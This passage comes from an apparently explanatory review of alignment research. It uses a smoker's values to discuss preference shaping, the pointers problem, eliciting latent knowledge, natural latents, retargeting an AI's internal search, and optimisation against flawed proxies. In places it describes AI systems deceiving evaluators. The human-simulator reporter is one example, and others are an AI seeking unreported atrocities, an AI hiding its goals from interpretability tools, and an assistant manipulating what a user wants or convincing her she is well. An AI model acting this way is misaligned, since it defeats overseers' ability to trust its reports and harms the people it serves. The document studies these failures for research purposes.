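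| Shards | The influences on her decisions, what triggers them and how they combine | What the balcony, the kiosk and her daughter's photograph each make her more likely to do |
| Reward as evidence | The values that best summarise her reward signals, after allowing for distortions | What she would still care about once nicotine's effects were explained away |
| Reasons, roles and norms | The considerations she accepts, and where they leave a choice open | What her promise requires, and whether thrift or health matters to her too |

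A brain scan could not supply everything in the last row, because what a promise requires depends partly on rules she shares with other people. If Aronowitz is right, the AI would also have to learn which options occur to her and which never do. Several of the models also imply that the AI would have to predict how these things work in situations she has never faced. Separately, it might not be possible to state her values in the terms an AI uses to describe the world.

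Asking her might not settle the matter, because on Kulveit's model a question can engage one subagent and not another. An assistant could therefore get different answers on the balcony and at breakfast. Sotala suggests that an AI could predict how a person would resolve such conflicts by reasoning about them. But resolving one dilemma may weaken an intuition that matters for the next, so the order of the questions could affect which values she ends up with. Sotala also considers letting the AI nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, as long as her present values allow it.

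In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems shape people's preferences whether or not their designers intend it. They describe preferences as having four layers, all of which can change: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. People also form preferences while using tools, talking to others and answering questions. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two things, people often come to like the chosen one more, especially if their initial preference was weak.

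Kanwal and Tran think an assistant used every day would have similar effects on a larger scale. They cite users who become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and companions, and an experiment in which cooperation across a whole network rose after simple automated agents encouraged selected pairs of people to cooperate. They want designers to treat alignment as controlling how an AI influences preferences over time, so that the changes remain coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection.

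Much of their evidence concerns the influence of question wording, earlier media and other people, so it does not establish how strongly today's AI systems affect what their users want. The effect probably also differs between layers. Broad values are fairly stable, so a few conversations are more likely to change a short-term want than a value like benevolence. The requirement that people accept the changes on reflection is also hard to apply. If an assistant spends a year encouraging the smoker to think of herself as a non-smoker, she may well approve of the result, but the assistant will have helped form the standards she uses to judge it.

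## Whether human values can be stated in an AI's model of the world

Even if researchers had settled what the smoker values, an AI could serve those values only if it could work out, from its own model of the world, whether a plan would satisfy them. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth called the difficulty of doing this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

### What people's values refer to

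Wentworth starts from the claim that people care about the world itself, not their estimates of it. The smoker wants her daughter to be happy, so if her daughter is miserable and hides it, the smoker does not have what she wants, even if she never finds out. Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the buyer doesn't get what she paid for, though she may never know.

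Some readers doubted this. One suggested that he wants his friends' happiness to be real only because he would probably discover a deception later and be upset. The plaque is a counterexample for anyone who shares Wentworth's reaction to it, because that deception is never discovered. Another reader pointed out that people who say they care about distant strangers give little money to help them. This suggests that they care less than they claim, but even slight concern for a stranger is about the stranger, not an estimate of him.

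The next claim is that people mostly care about latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly. They don't value patterns of light on the retina. Nor do they value arrangements of atoms as such, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They value friends, trees and health, which their brains infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth models a person as choosing the action a that maximises

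E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here X stands for all the variables in her model of the world, u is her utility function, A is her action, and "do" means that she sets the action herself. The expectation E comes from her own model, because u has a definite meaning only there.

A person can value things she never thinks about. If her utility is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ) and her choice affects only X₃, she needs to compare only the values of f(X₃). The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai can be another term in the sum, although she never has to calculate it. Her choices then give no evidence of how much she values his happiness.

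Finally, the variables a person's values depend on may match nothing in the AI's model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. She wants them to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as success. Other concepts seem to refer to something real. Even an alien would probably notice the pattern people call "tree", because it could learn about other trees by examining one.

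An AI trying to help the smoker will therefore make predictions as poor as hers if it uses her model of the world. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables her utility function takes as inputs. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the variables in her model, and to say what "corresponds" means.

### Why more feedback does not remove the problem

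Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The AI does not yet know that this matters to her, so it has no reason to draw her attention to it. Her ratings might look like this:

| World | Genocide | What the pictures show | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ordinary life | High |
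| 2 | Yes | Ordinary life | High |
| 3 | Yes | Ordinary life and a news report about mass graves | Low |

The rule "she dislikes genocide" wrongly predicts her rating of the second world, while the rule "she dislikes genocide in the news" fits all three ratings. An AI that learns from the ratings will prefer the rule about news, so it will look for worlds in which killings go unreported. A million more ratings of the same kind would only make it more confident in that rule. Better pictures would help with atrocities that somebody thinks to photograph, but nobody can inspect a whole world, and no picture shows whether a smiling person is happy.

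The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. She would then have to predict their consequences herself, which requires enough time and an accurate model of the world. Her model would also have to be able to represent the actions. A medieval farmer, for example, could not have ranked two plans for genetic engineering, however long he thought about them.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret unreliable feedback by modelling what the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. In the example, the high rating for the second world would be evidence that she believed it contained no genocide. This could correct the error, but only if the AI could represent her belief about genocide, which would still require some link between her concept and the AI's own model.

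### Several problems under one name

Abram Demski's follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates several problems that people tend to discuss together. He thinks Wentworth mainly describes the ontology mismatch, along with part of the problem of amplified values.

| Problem | In the smoker's case |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | She cannot weigh every consequence of a new tobacco law, so it is unclear what would count as her full verdict on it |
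| Compressed pointer | Engineers cannot write down all her values, so they must direct the AI to learn them from a little information |
| Identifiability | Her conduct fits many combinations of goals and biases |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI may have no variable for what she calls health |
| Manipulation | The AI could make her want cigarettes, which are easier to supply than a recovery |

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model every link between the symptoms and have no variable for depression. If someone asked this AI to cure her depression, it could go wrong by convincing her that she was cured, or by using her cruder model and giving her poor treatment.

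Wentworth would translate a person's concept into the AI's model as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the person has no particular reason to want the nearest one. He proposes that the AI should use whatever model she would expect to track what she cares about. For example, if a psychiatrist's new theory of depression has already led to better treatments, she could reasonably trust his judgement of how depressed she is over her own, even if she can't follow the theory.

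Demski's proposal depends on how the AI earns this trust. He wants its estimates to track the true state of her depression, as she understands it. If engineers rewarded the AI for agreeing with her estimates, it would learn to fool her. But engineers can't directly measure the true state, so the proposal describes success without giving a way to train for it.

Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example. If someone's concern for ghosts goes no further than lighting incense, an AI that finds no ghosts can ignore it. But suppose a person justifies honesty, hard work and family loyalty by saying that they please the ghosts of her ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, she might keep all these values, abandon them and keep only pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which of them she would have held anyway. She may not trust her own first reaction, so an AI could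 not learn what she values by predicting it.

A commenter on the follow-up replied that only a few of a person's values would really depend on ghosts, and the rest would still guide her. Haidt's finding that people often justify a judgement after making it supports this reply. She may be honest for other reasons and talk about her ancestors only to justify it.

### Whether the problem depends on a perfect maximiser

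Wentworth models a person as an ideal expected-utility maximiser, but the choice experiments show that people do not behave like one. Commenters on Demski's essay raised this objection, and one added that people have no fixed, precise values for an AI's values to approximate.

Wentworth accepts that a person's preferences probably have gaps, and points out that a set of utility functions can represent such partial preferences. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Each function takes latent variables as inputs, so the AI still needs to know what all those variables refer to.

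Vagueness is a more serious objection. If "health" has no exact boundaries in the smoker's mind, several slightly different translations may be equally faithful, which makes it easier to find an acceptable one. But an AI that searches hard for the best plan may find plans on which the translations disagree, and her present concept would not determine which translation to use.

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought it neglected that people learn. On this view, the smoker's present model is one of many hypotheses she could come to accept about the world, and her utility function has to apply to all of them. The reviewer suggests giving each richer hypothesis a function ι that interprets its states s in terms of a basic model, so that the reward is r(ι(s)). The reviewer also asks how the AI could do better than the smoker if it starts from her own assumptions about the world and she already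 acts nearly as well as those assumptions allow. The suggested answer is that the AI has other ways to observe and act, including access to a computer.

### When an agent's own model changes

The same reviewer noted that the problem was not new. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) had considered a single agent that replaces its model of the world. His example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal may have no meaning in the model it uses to plan.

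A common thought experiment in alignment research concerns a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later describes the world in terms of quantum fields, no part of its model is labelled "carbon atom", and it has to decide which states of the fields count as diamond. If it chose badly, it would pursue something other than diamond with the same skill. Human values involve concepts such as friendship and health, which are far more complex than diamond.

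Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine want it to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy for that.

He instead looks for a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of a state is the expected value of the old utility function U under that translation. He chooses φ, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. An agent should be able to translate a state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, with as little error as possible. The two models should also predict similar observations.

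De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one, and the middle position matched each of the old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If it had valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle position would be worth about 1.5.

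This answer is sensible, but the problem is very small. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also compares states only by what they lead to and what the agent would observe. If two states produce the same observations whatever the agent does, the method treats them as the same, although people care about some of these differences, such as whether the plaque is still on the spacecraft.

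### Asking an AI what it knows

If nobody can write the translation by hand, an AI might learn it by answering questions in human terms. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this idea using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The AI that controls the vault's equipment includes a predictor, which takes in the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

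Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't judge.

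At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and works out which of these places they correspond to. The human simulator instead calculates what a person would conclude from watching the video.

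Both reporters give the right answer whenever people can see what happened. If a thief has replaced the camera's picture, the translator says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is still there. Both fit the training examples equally well unless the people labelling them make a mistake, in which case the simulator fits better because it copies the mistake. The AI that learned to dislike only reported genocide made the same kind of error as the simulator.

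Several proposed remedies have failed against counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible situations that fit what a person sees.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this difficulty. One case is an evaluator who judges every training answer correctly but would make mistakes in some situation outside training, such as an engineer who labels ordinary code correctly but would miss a subtle flaw hidden on purpose. If a training method treats all systems that perform optimally in training alike, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of reporting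 its own belief. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator.

The result for perfect feedback rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonest systems are likely. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, and researchers can examine a system's internals as well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), for example, describes a search for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI use the same variables, which leaves out the pointers problem. Getting an honest answer can therefore be hard even when the question has the same meaning for both.

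Language models usually understand what people mean by ordinary requests, which counts against the older worry that an AI would lack human concepts altogether. This doesn't solve the pointers problem, because a model can understand a request without acting on its meaning. Wentworth imagines engineers training an AI to maximise how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still supply a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button. Even if the AI's model contains variables that represent what he means, engineers need to find them to prevent this.

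### Concepts that different minds would share

The main reason to think human values can be stated in an AI's model of the world is the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many different learners would arrive at the same concepts because the structure of the world favours those concepts. If human values refer to such concepts, a capable AI should have counterparts of those concepts in its own model.

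*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives several reasons to expect this. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise. Researchers have also successfully joined parts of different networks and merged whole ones. Work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

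This evidence supports convergence among today's networks better than it supports the general hypothesis. Most of these networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may have copied human concepts that they would not have formed by observing the world alone. An AI that had copied our concepts would still be useful for alignment, but it might lose them if later training rewarded it for predicting or controlling things that people understand badly.

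Wentworth and Lorell also ask when one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

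The first condition, mediation, is that the two parts are independent once Λ is known. The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to recover Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. An observer can work it out from any large region of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about a distant region from the motion of the molecules in this one.

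Suppose that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. If she can recover her variable from either part, it consists of information that the parts share. Bob's variable contains all such information because it satisfies mediation, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. To guarantee the result in both cases, hers must be a function of each, which is what redundancy requires. Similar results hold when the conditions are only approximately true.

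Their numerical example shows how the two conditions work together. Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 flips, and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation, because anyone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, nearly satisfies redundancy, because the medians of the two batches differ only about 1.8% of the time, averaged over all possible biases. They almost never differ if the coin's chance of heads is 60%, but they differ nearly 40% of the time if it is 51%.

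The bias therefore nearly determines the median. Before any flips, Carol's uncertainty about the first median is about 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Seeing only the second batch reduces it to about 0.06 bits, and knowing only the bias reduces it to about 0.04 bits. So an AI that represented only the bias could serve someone who cared only about which side was ahead.

The translation doesn't work in reverse, because knowing that heads came up more often doesn't reveal the bias. Neither quantity is exactly a natural latent. The median fails mediation because we would expect far more heads in the second batch after 900 heads in the first than after 510. The bias fails exact redundancy because a single batch gives only an estimate of it, usually to within about three percentage points.

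### Whether values are natural latents

Some things people value may well meet the conditions, at least roughly. Many parts of the world carry overlapping information about trees and other physical objects. Depression fits the conditions less well if the psychologists who describe it as a network of symptoms are right. When one symptom directly causes another, the two remain linked even if the overall severity is known, so severity does not satisfy mediation. Health may have the same problem, since damage to one organ can damage another.

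A person's values as a whole are less likely to qualify. Suppose the two parts are the smoker's conduct at work and at home. Even given her values, the two are not independent, because tiredness, habits and knowledge also affect both. Neither part reveals all her values, since her colleagues may never see how she treats her daughter. The same difficulty arises over time, because people's answers to the values questionnaires change over the years.

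"Human values" in general would have to be recoverable from any large sample of people. Some facts about them probably are, such as that people avoid pain and care about their children. These facts need only satisfy redundancy, like the median in Carol's experiment. If an AI's model captures everything the samples have in common, it also determines these facts. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for finer rankings, such as how much a promise should count against a craving, because people and cultures differ on them. An AI might still represent those rankings well, but engineers would have to show that by experiment.

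Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, without providing it or limiting how complicated it can be. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the parts in question, but people want a powerful AI partly because it would predict better than they do.

For a model trained on text, the choice of parts also affects which values it would learn. If the parts were two large halves of a library, they would share much information about what people say matters to them, and a good model of either half would have to capture it. They would also share widespread prejudices and flattering things that people write about themselves. The variable that the theorem covers would contain all of this, without marking what people would endorse.

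## Proposals to make a located concept the AI's goal

An AI could have an accurate concept of the smoker's health and use it only to predict what she will buy. Wentworth calls his proposal for turning such a concept into the AI's goal "retargeting the search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he observes that many alignment schemes would work better if researchers had excellent interpretability tools, meaning tools for reading what happens inside a trained model. With such tools, he argues, engineers could skip the schemes and set the AI's goal directly, in three steps:

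1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever it should pursue, such as human values or the user's intentions.
2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for ways to satisfy the concept.

The third step would be easy if an AI planned the way a route planner does. The same program can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or any other city, and the user can change the destination without changing anything else. Engineers could likewise replace a goal such as "the smoker keeps paying for the app" with "the smoker is healthy".

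Retargeting would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the goal its designers chose. The designers would still have to choose a good goal. They would probably also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, while the search process was still forming, so that the AI never became capable while pursuing the wrong goal. Wentworth kept the proposal as his aim in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research.

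### Whether the AI has the right concept

The first assumption is that the AI has a usable concept of the target, which Wentworth expects because of natural abstractions. But the concept may be fuzzy. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a system represents things only as precisely as its training requires. A model that learned about health from ordinary writing could be accurate about colds and diets but vague about treatments nobody has invented yet.

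If the AI has no single concept that fits, engineers have to describe the target using the concepts it does have. The fewer of our concepts it shares, the longer the description has to be. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with an AI that has concepts of feathers and of walking on two legs but not of humans. Engineers who want humans to exist might ask for featherless bipeds. A plucked chicken also fits that description, so they have to exclude chickens, and then any other non-humans that fit.

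Wentworth expects that engineers will have to write the target in the AI's concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". A commenter on his 2025 update is more pessimistic. He thinks that concepts such as love and humour, and the way people would revise their values after reflection, depend on how human minds are built. An AI with a different kind of mind might therefore match our present judgements but still extend them wrongly.

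### Whether the AI has a search process to redirect

The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process, which can accept many different goals. The usual argument, from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is that training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search procedure takes up less space than a stored response to every situation. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth adds that search naturally breaks problems into smaller ones, so it has to keep accepting new goals. For example, to get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a new destination.

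Rohin Shah, commenting on the original proposal, thought the assumption was probably false for the systems that matter, because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and the arguments for it are weak. Computation also limits search, since a model that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the result then depends mostly on whatever proposes those plans. If that part of an assistant proposes only ways to keep the smoker paying, giving the assistant a new goal will only make it choose the healthiest of them.

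Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. This shortcut works for any exit because it depends on the maze and very little on the goal.

Other shortcuts do depend on the goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. If engineers changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those rules and its stored table of endgames would be useless. He expects retargeted AIs to be so inefficient that unmodified ones outcompete them. A defender of the proposal answered that an AI has to generalise well to count as generally intelligent, and that pursuing human values inefficiently might be good enough if engineers could retarget all the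 relevant AIs.

Shah also asked which search to retarget, since an AI may start a new one for every subgoal. Wentworth would retarget only the outermost search and let the AI keep setting its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could be structured this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he expected most systems to rely on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

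Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. He pointed to an acquaintance whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and resolving neighbours' complaints at a party. He argued that someone who can do all this must have a search process that accepts almost any task.

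The experiments in earlier sections support Wentworth on short tasks. People adopted abstract images as goals for a single trial, and the brain's value signals followed whichever goal participants had just adopted. But adopting a goal for a short task is very different from changing what a person values most in life. If the smoker's values consist of many influences that different situations trigger, as shard theory proposes, an edit that made her plan to quit would still leave her wanting to smoke when she was on the balcony. Her other concerns might also lead her to drop the new goal later. An AI with equally scattered goals would have the same problem.

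### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Researchers have tried to find and change internal goals in small networks that play games. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The network seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

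The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a grid of activations that forms a rough map of the maze, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven with those from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

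Mini and colleagues then raised one of the 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by averaging the probabilities of the correct steps along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These averages are per step, and a network that took each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Moving the actual cheese redirected the network better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

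The edits probably changed where the network located the cheese but left its pursuit of cheese unchanged. When the researchers subtracted the activity that the cheese normally causes, the network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. Adding more of that activity did not make it seek cheese more. Similarly, someone could redirect the smoker's evening walk by moving the kiosk, without changing her wish to smoke. Retargeting would have to make the network seek something other than cheese.

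### Finding a search process in a puzzle-solving network

Two studies from 2025 give better evidence about search. Both concern networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole board. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers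 made it wait five steps before its first move.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the agent would plan the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random edits | Box takes the long route | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
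| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied enormously, so those columns give only a rough baseline. Even so, the agent evidently uses the plan that the probes detect.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also tried to change the agent's next move, which worked in 99.7% of cases when they edited the channels closest to the output, 86.3% when they edited the planned paths of boxes, and 53.2% when they edited the agent's own planned path. The agent's own planned path matters only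 when it isn't pushing a box.

The network builds these paths with small sets of weights that extend a path by one square at a time. Negative activations at walls and other obstacles stop a path and make the network remove the path's last few steps, so another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

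Training can therefore produce a search process that nobody designed, which supports half of the second assumption. The other half is that engineers can give the process a new goal, but these edits changed only the agent's route or next move. Some of the network's weights start paths at the boxes and targets, so part of the goal seems to be built into the search. Engineers might have to alter those weights to change the goal, which would be harder than replacing a destination. It would also be harder to tell whether an edit had worked, because the concept would be far less definite than a position on a board.

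### Reading an AI's own intentions

Researchers can find a model's concept of health by showing it many texts about health and recording which activations respond. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal pointed out that this method doesn't work for finding the AI's own intentions. No text reliably makes an AI intend something, and a story about a character who intends to deceive will activate the concept of deception even in an honest model. The second step of retargeting may therefore be harder than the first.

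An AI that already had a goal of its own might also hide it. One suggested remedy is to run the interpretability tools continuously from the start of training, so that researchers see a goal before the AI can hide it, although this could be very expensive. Reading the goal would be useful even if nobody could rewire it, because engineers could stop the training, change it and restart.

These proposals depend on tools that do not exist yet. *The Plan* (2023) takes as its baseline ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. ROME can, for example, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But a goal may not be stored as compactly as a fact. In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls it a wide open question how networks represent the structure of the world. Some researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that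 his team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it can test on practical safety problems.

Shah considers this dependence a serious disadvantage. In debate, an alignment scheme in which two AIs argue in front of a judge, even a crude tool could help one of them show that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information.

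### Whether knowing human values leads to caring about them

Language models already answer many moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about alignment, which they had long warned would be very difficult.

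Barnett argues that engineers need two things: a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and an AI that cares about maximising it. He argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, came close to providing the function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether it was good. Providing the function takes more than understanding human values, since an AI that only understood them might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

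He also argues that MIRI's researchers used to consider both parts hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. A year earlier, Soares had written that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

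In Barnett's account, the MIRI researchers reply that their argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values. Soares recalled people assuming that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. According to a reader's review of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky has added a note to his own essay denying that it is a parable about AI. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such good language abilities so early.

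MIRI's technical agenda uses contraception to illustrate the difference between knowing what was intended and caring about it. People kept using contraceptives after learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. One reason to expect the same of an AI is that bad predictions lead it to correct its beliefs, but nothing similar pushes its goals towards ours. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Natural selection couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because our ancestors lacked that concept. Language models understand helpfulness and honesty very early in their development, so training can use those concepts, which makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models pursue.

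This argument gives some reason for optimism, but training might still select the concept of what raters approve of instead of helpfulness. Barnett's function has a related weakness, because a model that rates an outcome as good may only be predicting what a person would say, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what their users mean and don't carry out instructions as literally and destructively as the broom did. This is good evidence against the older picture of an AI that rigidly follows a flawed instruction. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if engineers had a powerful search process maximise the function Barnett describes.

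### Strong search with a slightly wrong concept

Barnett thinks it's unreasonable to demand a function that judges outcomes better than people do. But a function can agree with people about nearly every ordinary outcome and still be badly wrong about a few strange ones, which a strong search process is likely to find. Wentworth himself warns that aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

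Suppose an assistant scores every possible plan for the smoker by its concept of her health. The score S of a plan is its true value V plus an error ε:

S = V + ε

The assistant searches through so many plans that the best one has a very high score. How good that plan really is depends on how common large errors are. For simplicity, let V and ε be independent and V follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a random plan does her neither good nor harm on average.

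If the errors also follow a bell curve, the expected true value of a plan with score s is

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

When the two variances are equal, this is s/2. A plan that scores 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. On a bell curve, the probability density at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). The density is therefore proportional to e⁻²⁵ for the even split and e⁻⁵⁰ for the other, so the even split is about 70 billion times more likely. Very large errors are so rare that a high score nearly always reflects substantial true value, and searching harder keeps finding better plans.

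Now suppose that the density of large errors falls only as 1/ε⁴. An error of 10 is then just 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. A score of 10 is now about 17,000 times likelier to be all error than an even split. For high scores, the expected true value is approximately

E[V | S = s] ≈ 4 · Var(V) / s

It therefore shrinks as the score rises. Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Exponential errors are a borderline case, in which the expected true value levels off.

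| How common large errors are | Expected true value at a score of 10 | At 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (light-tailed) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Exponential, density proportional to e^(−ε) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Density proportional to 1/ε⁴ (heavy-tailed) | about 0.4 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

Small random errors in estimating how much a diet or a nicotine patch would help her are probably light-tailed. Heavy tails are more likely when some plans exploit the concept itself. If the assistant's concept of health relies on what she and her doctors report, a plan that convinces them she is well could score far higher than any treatment.

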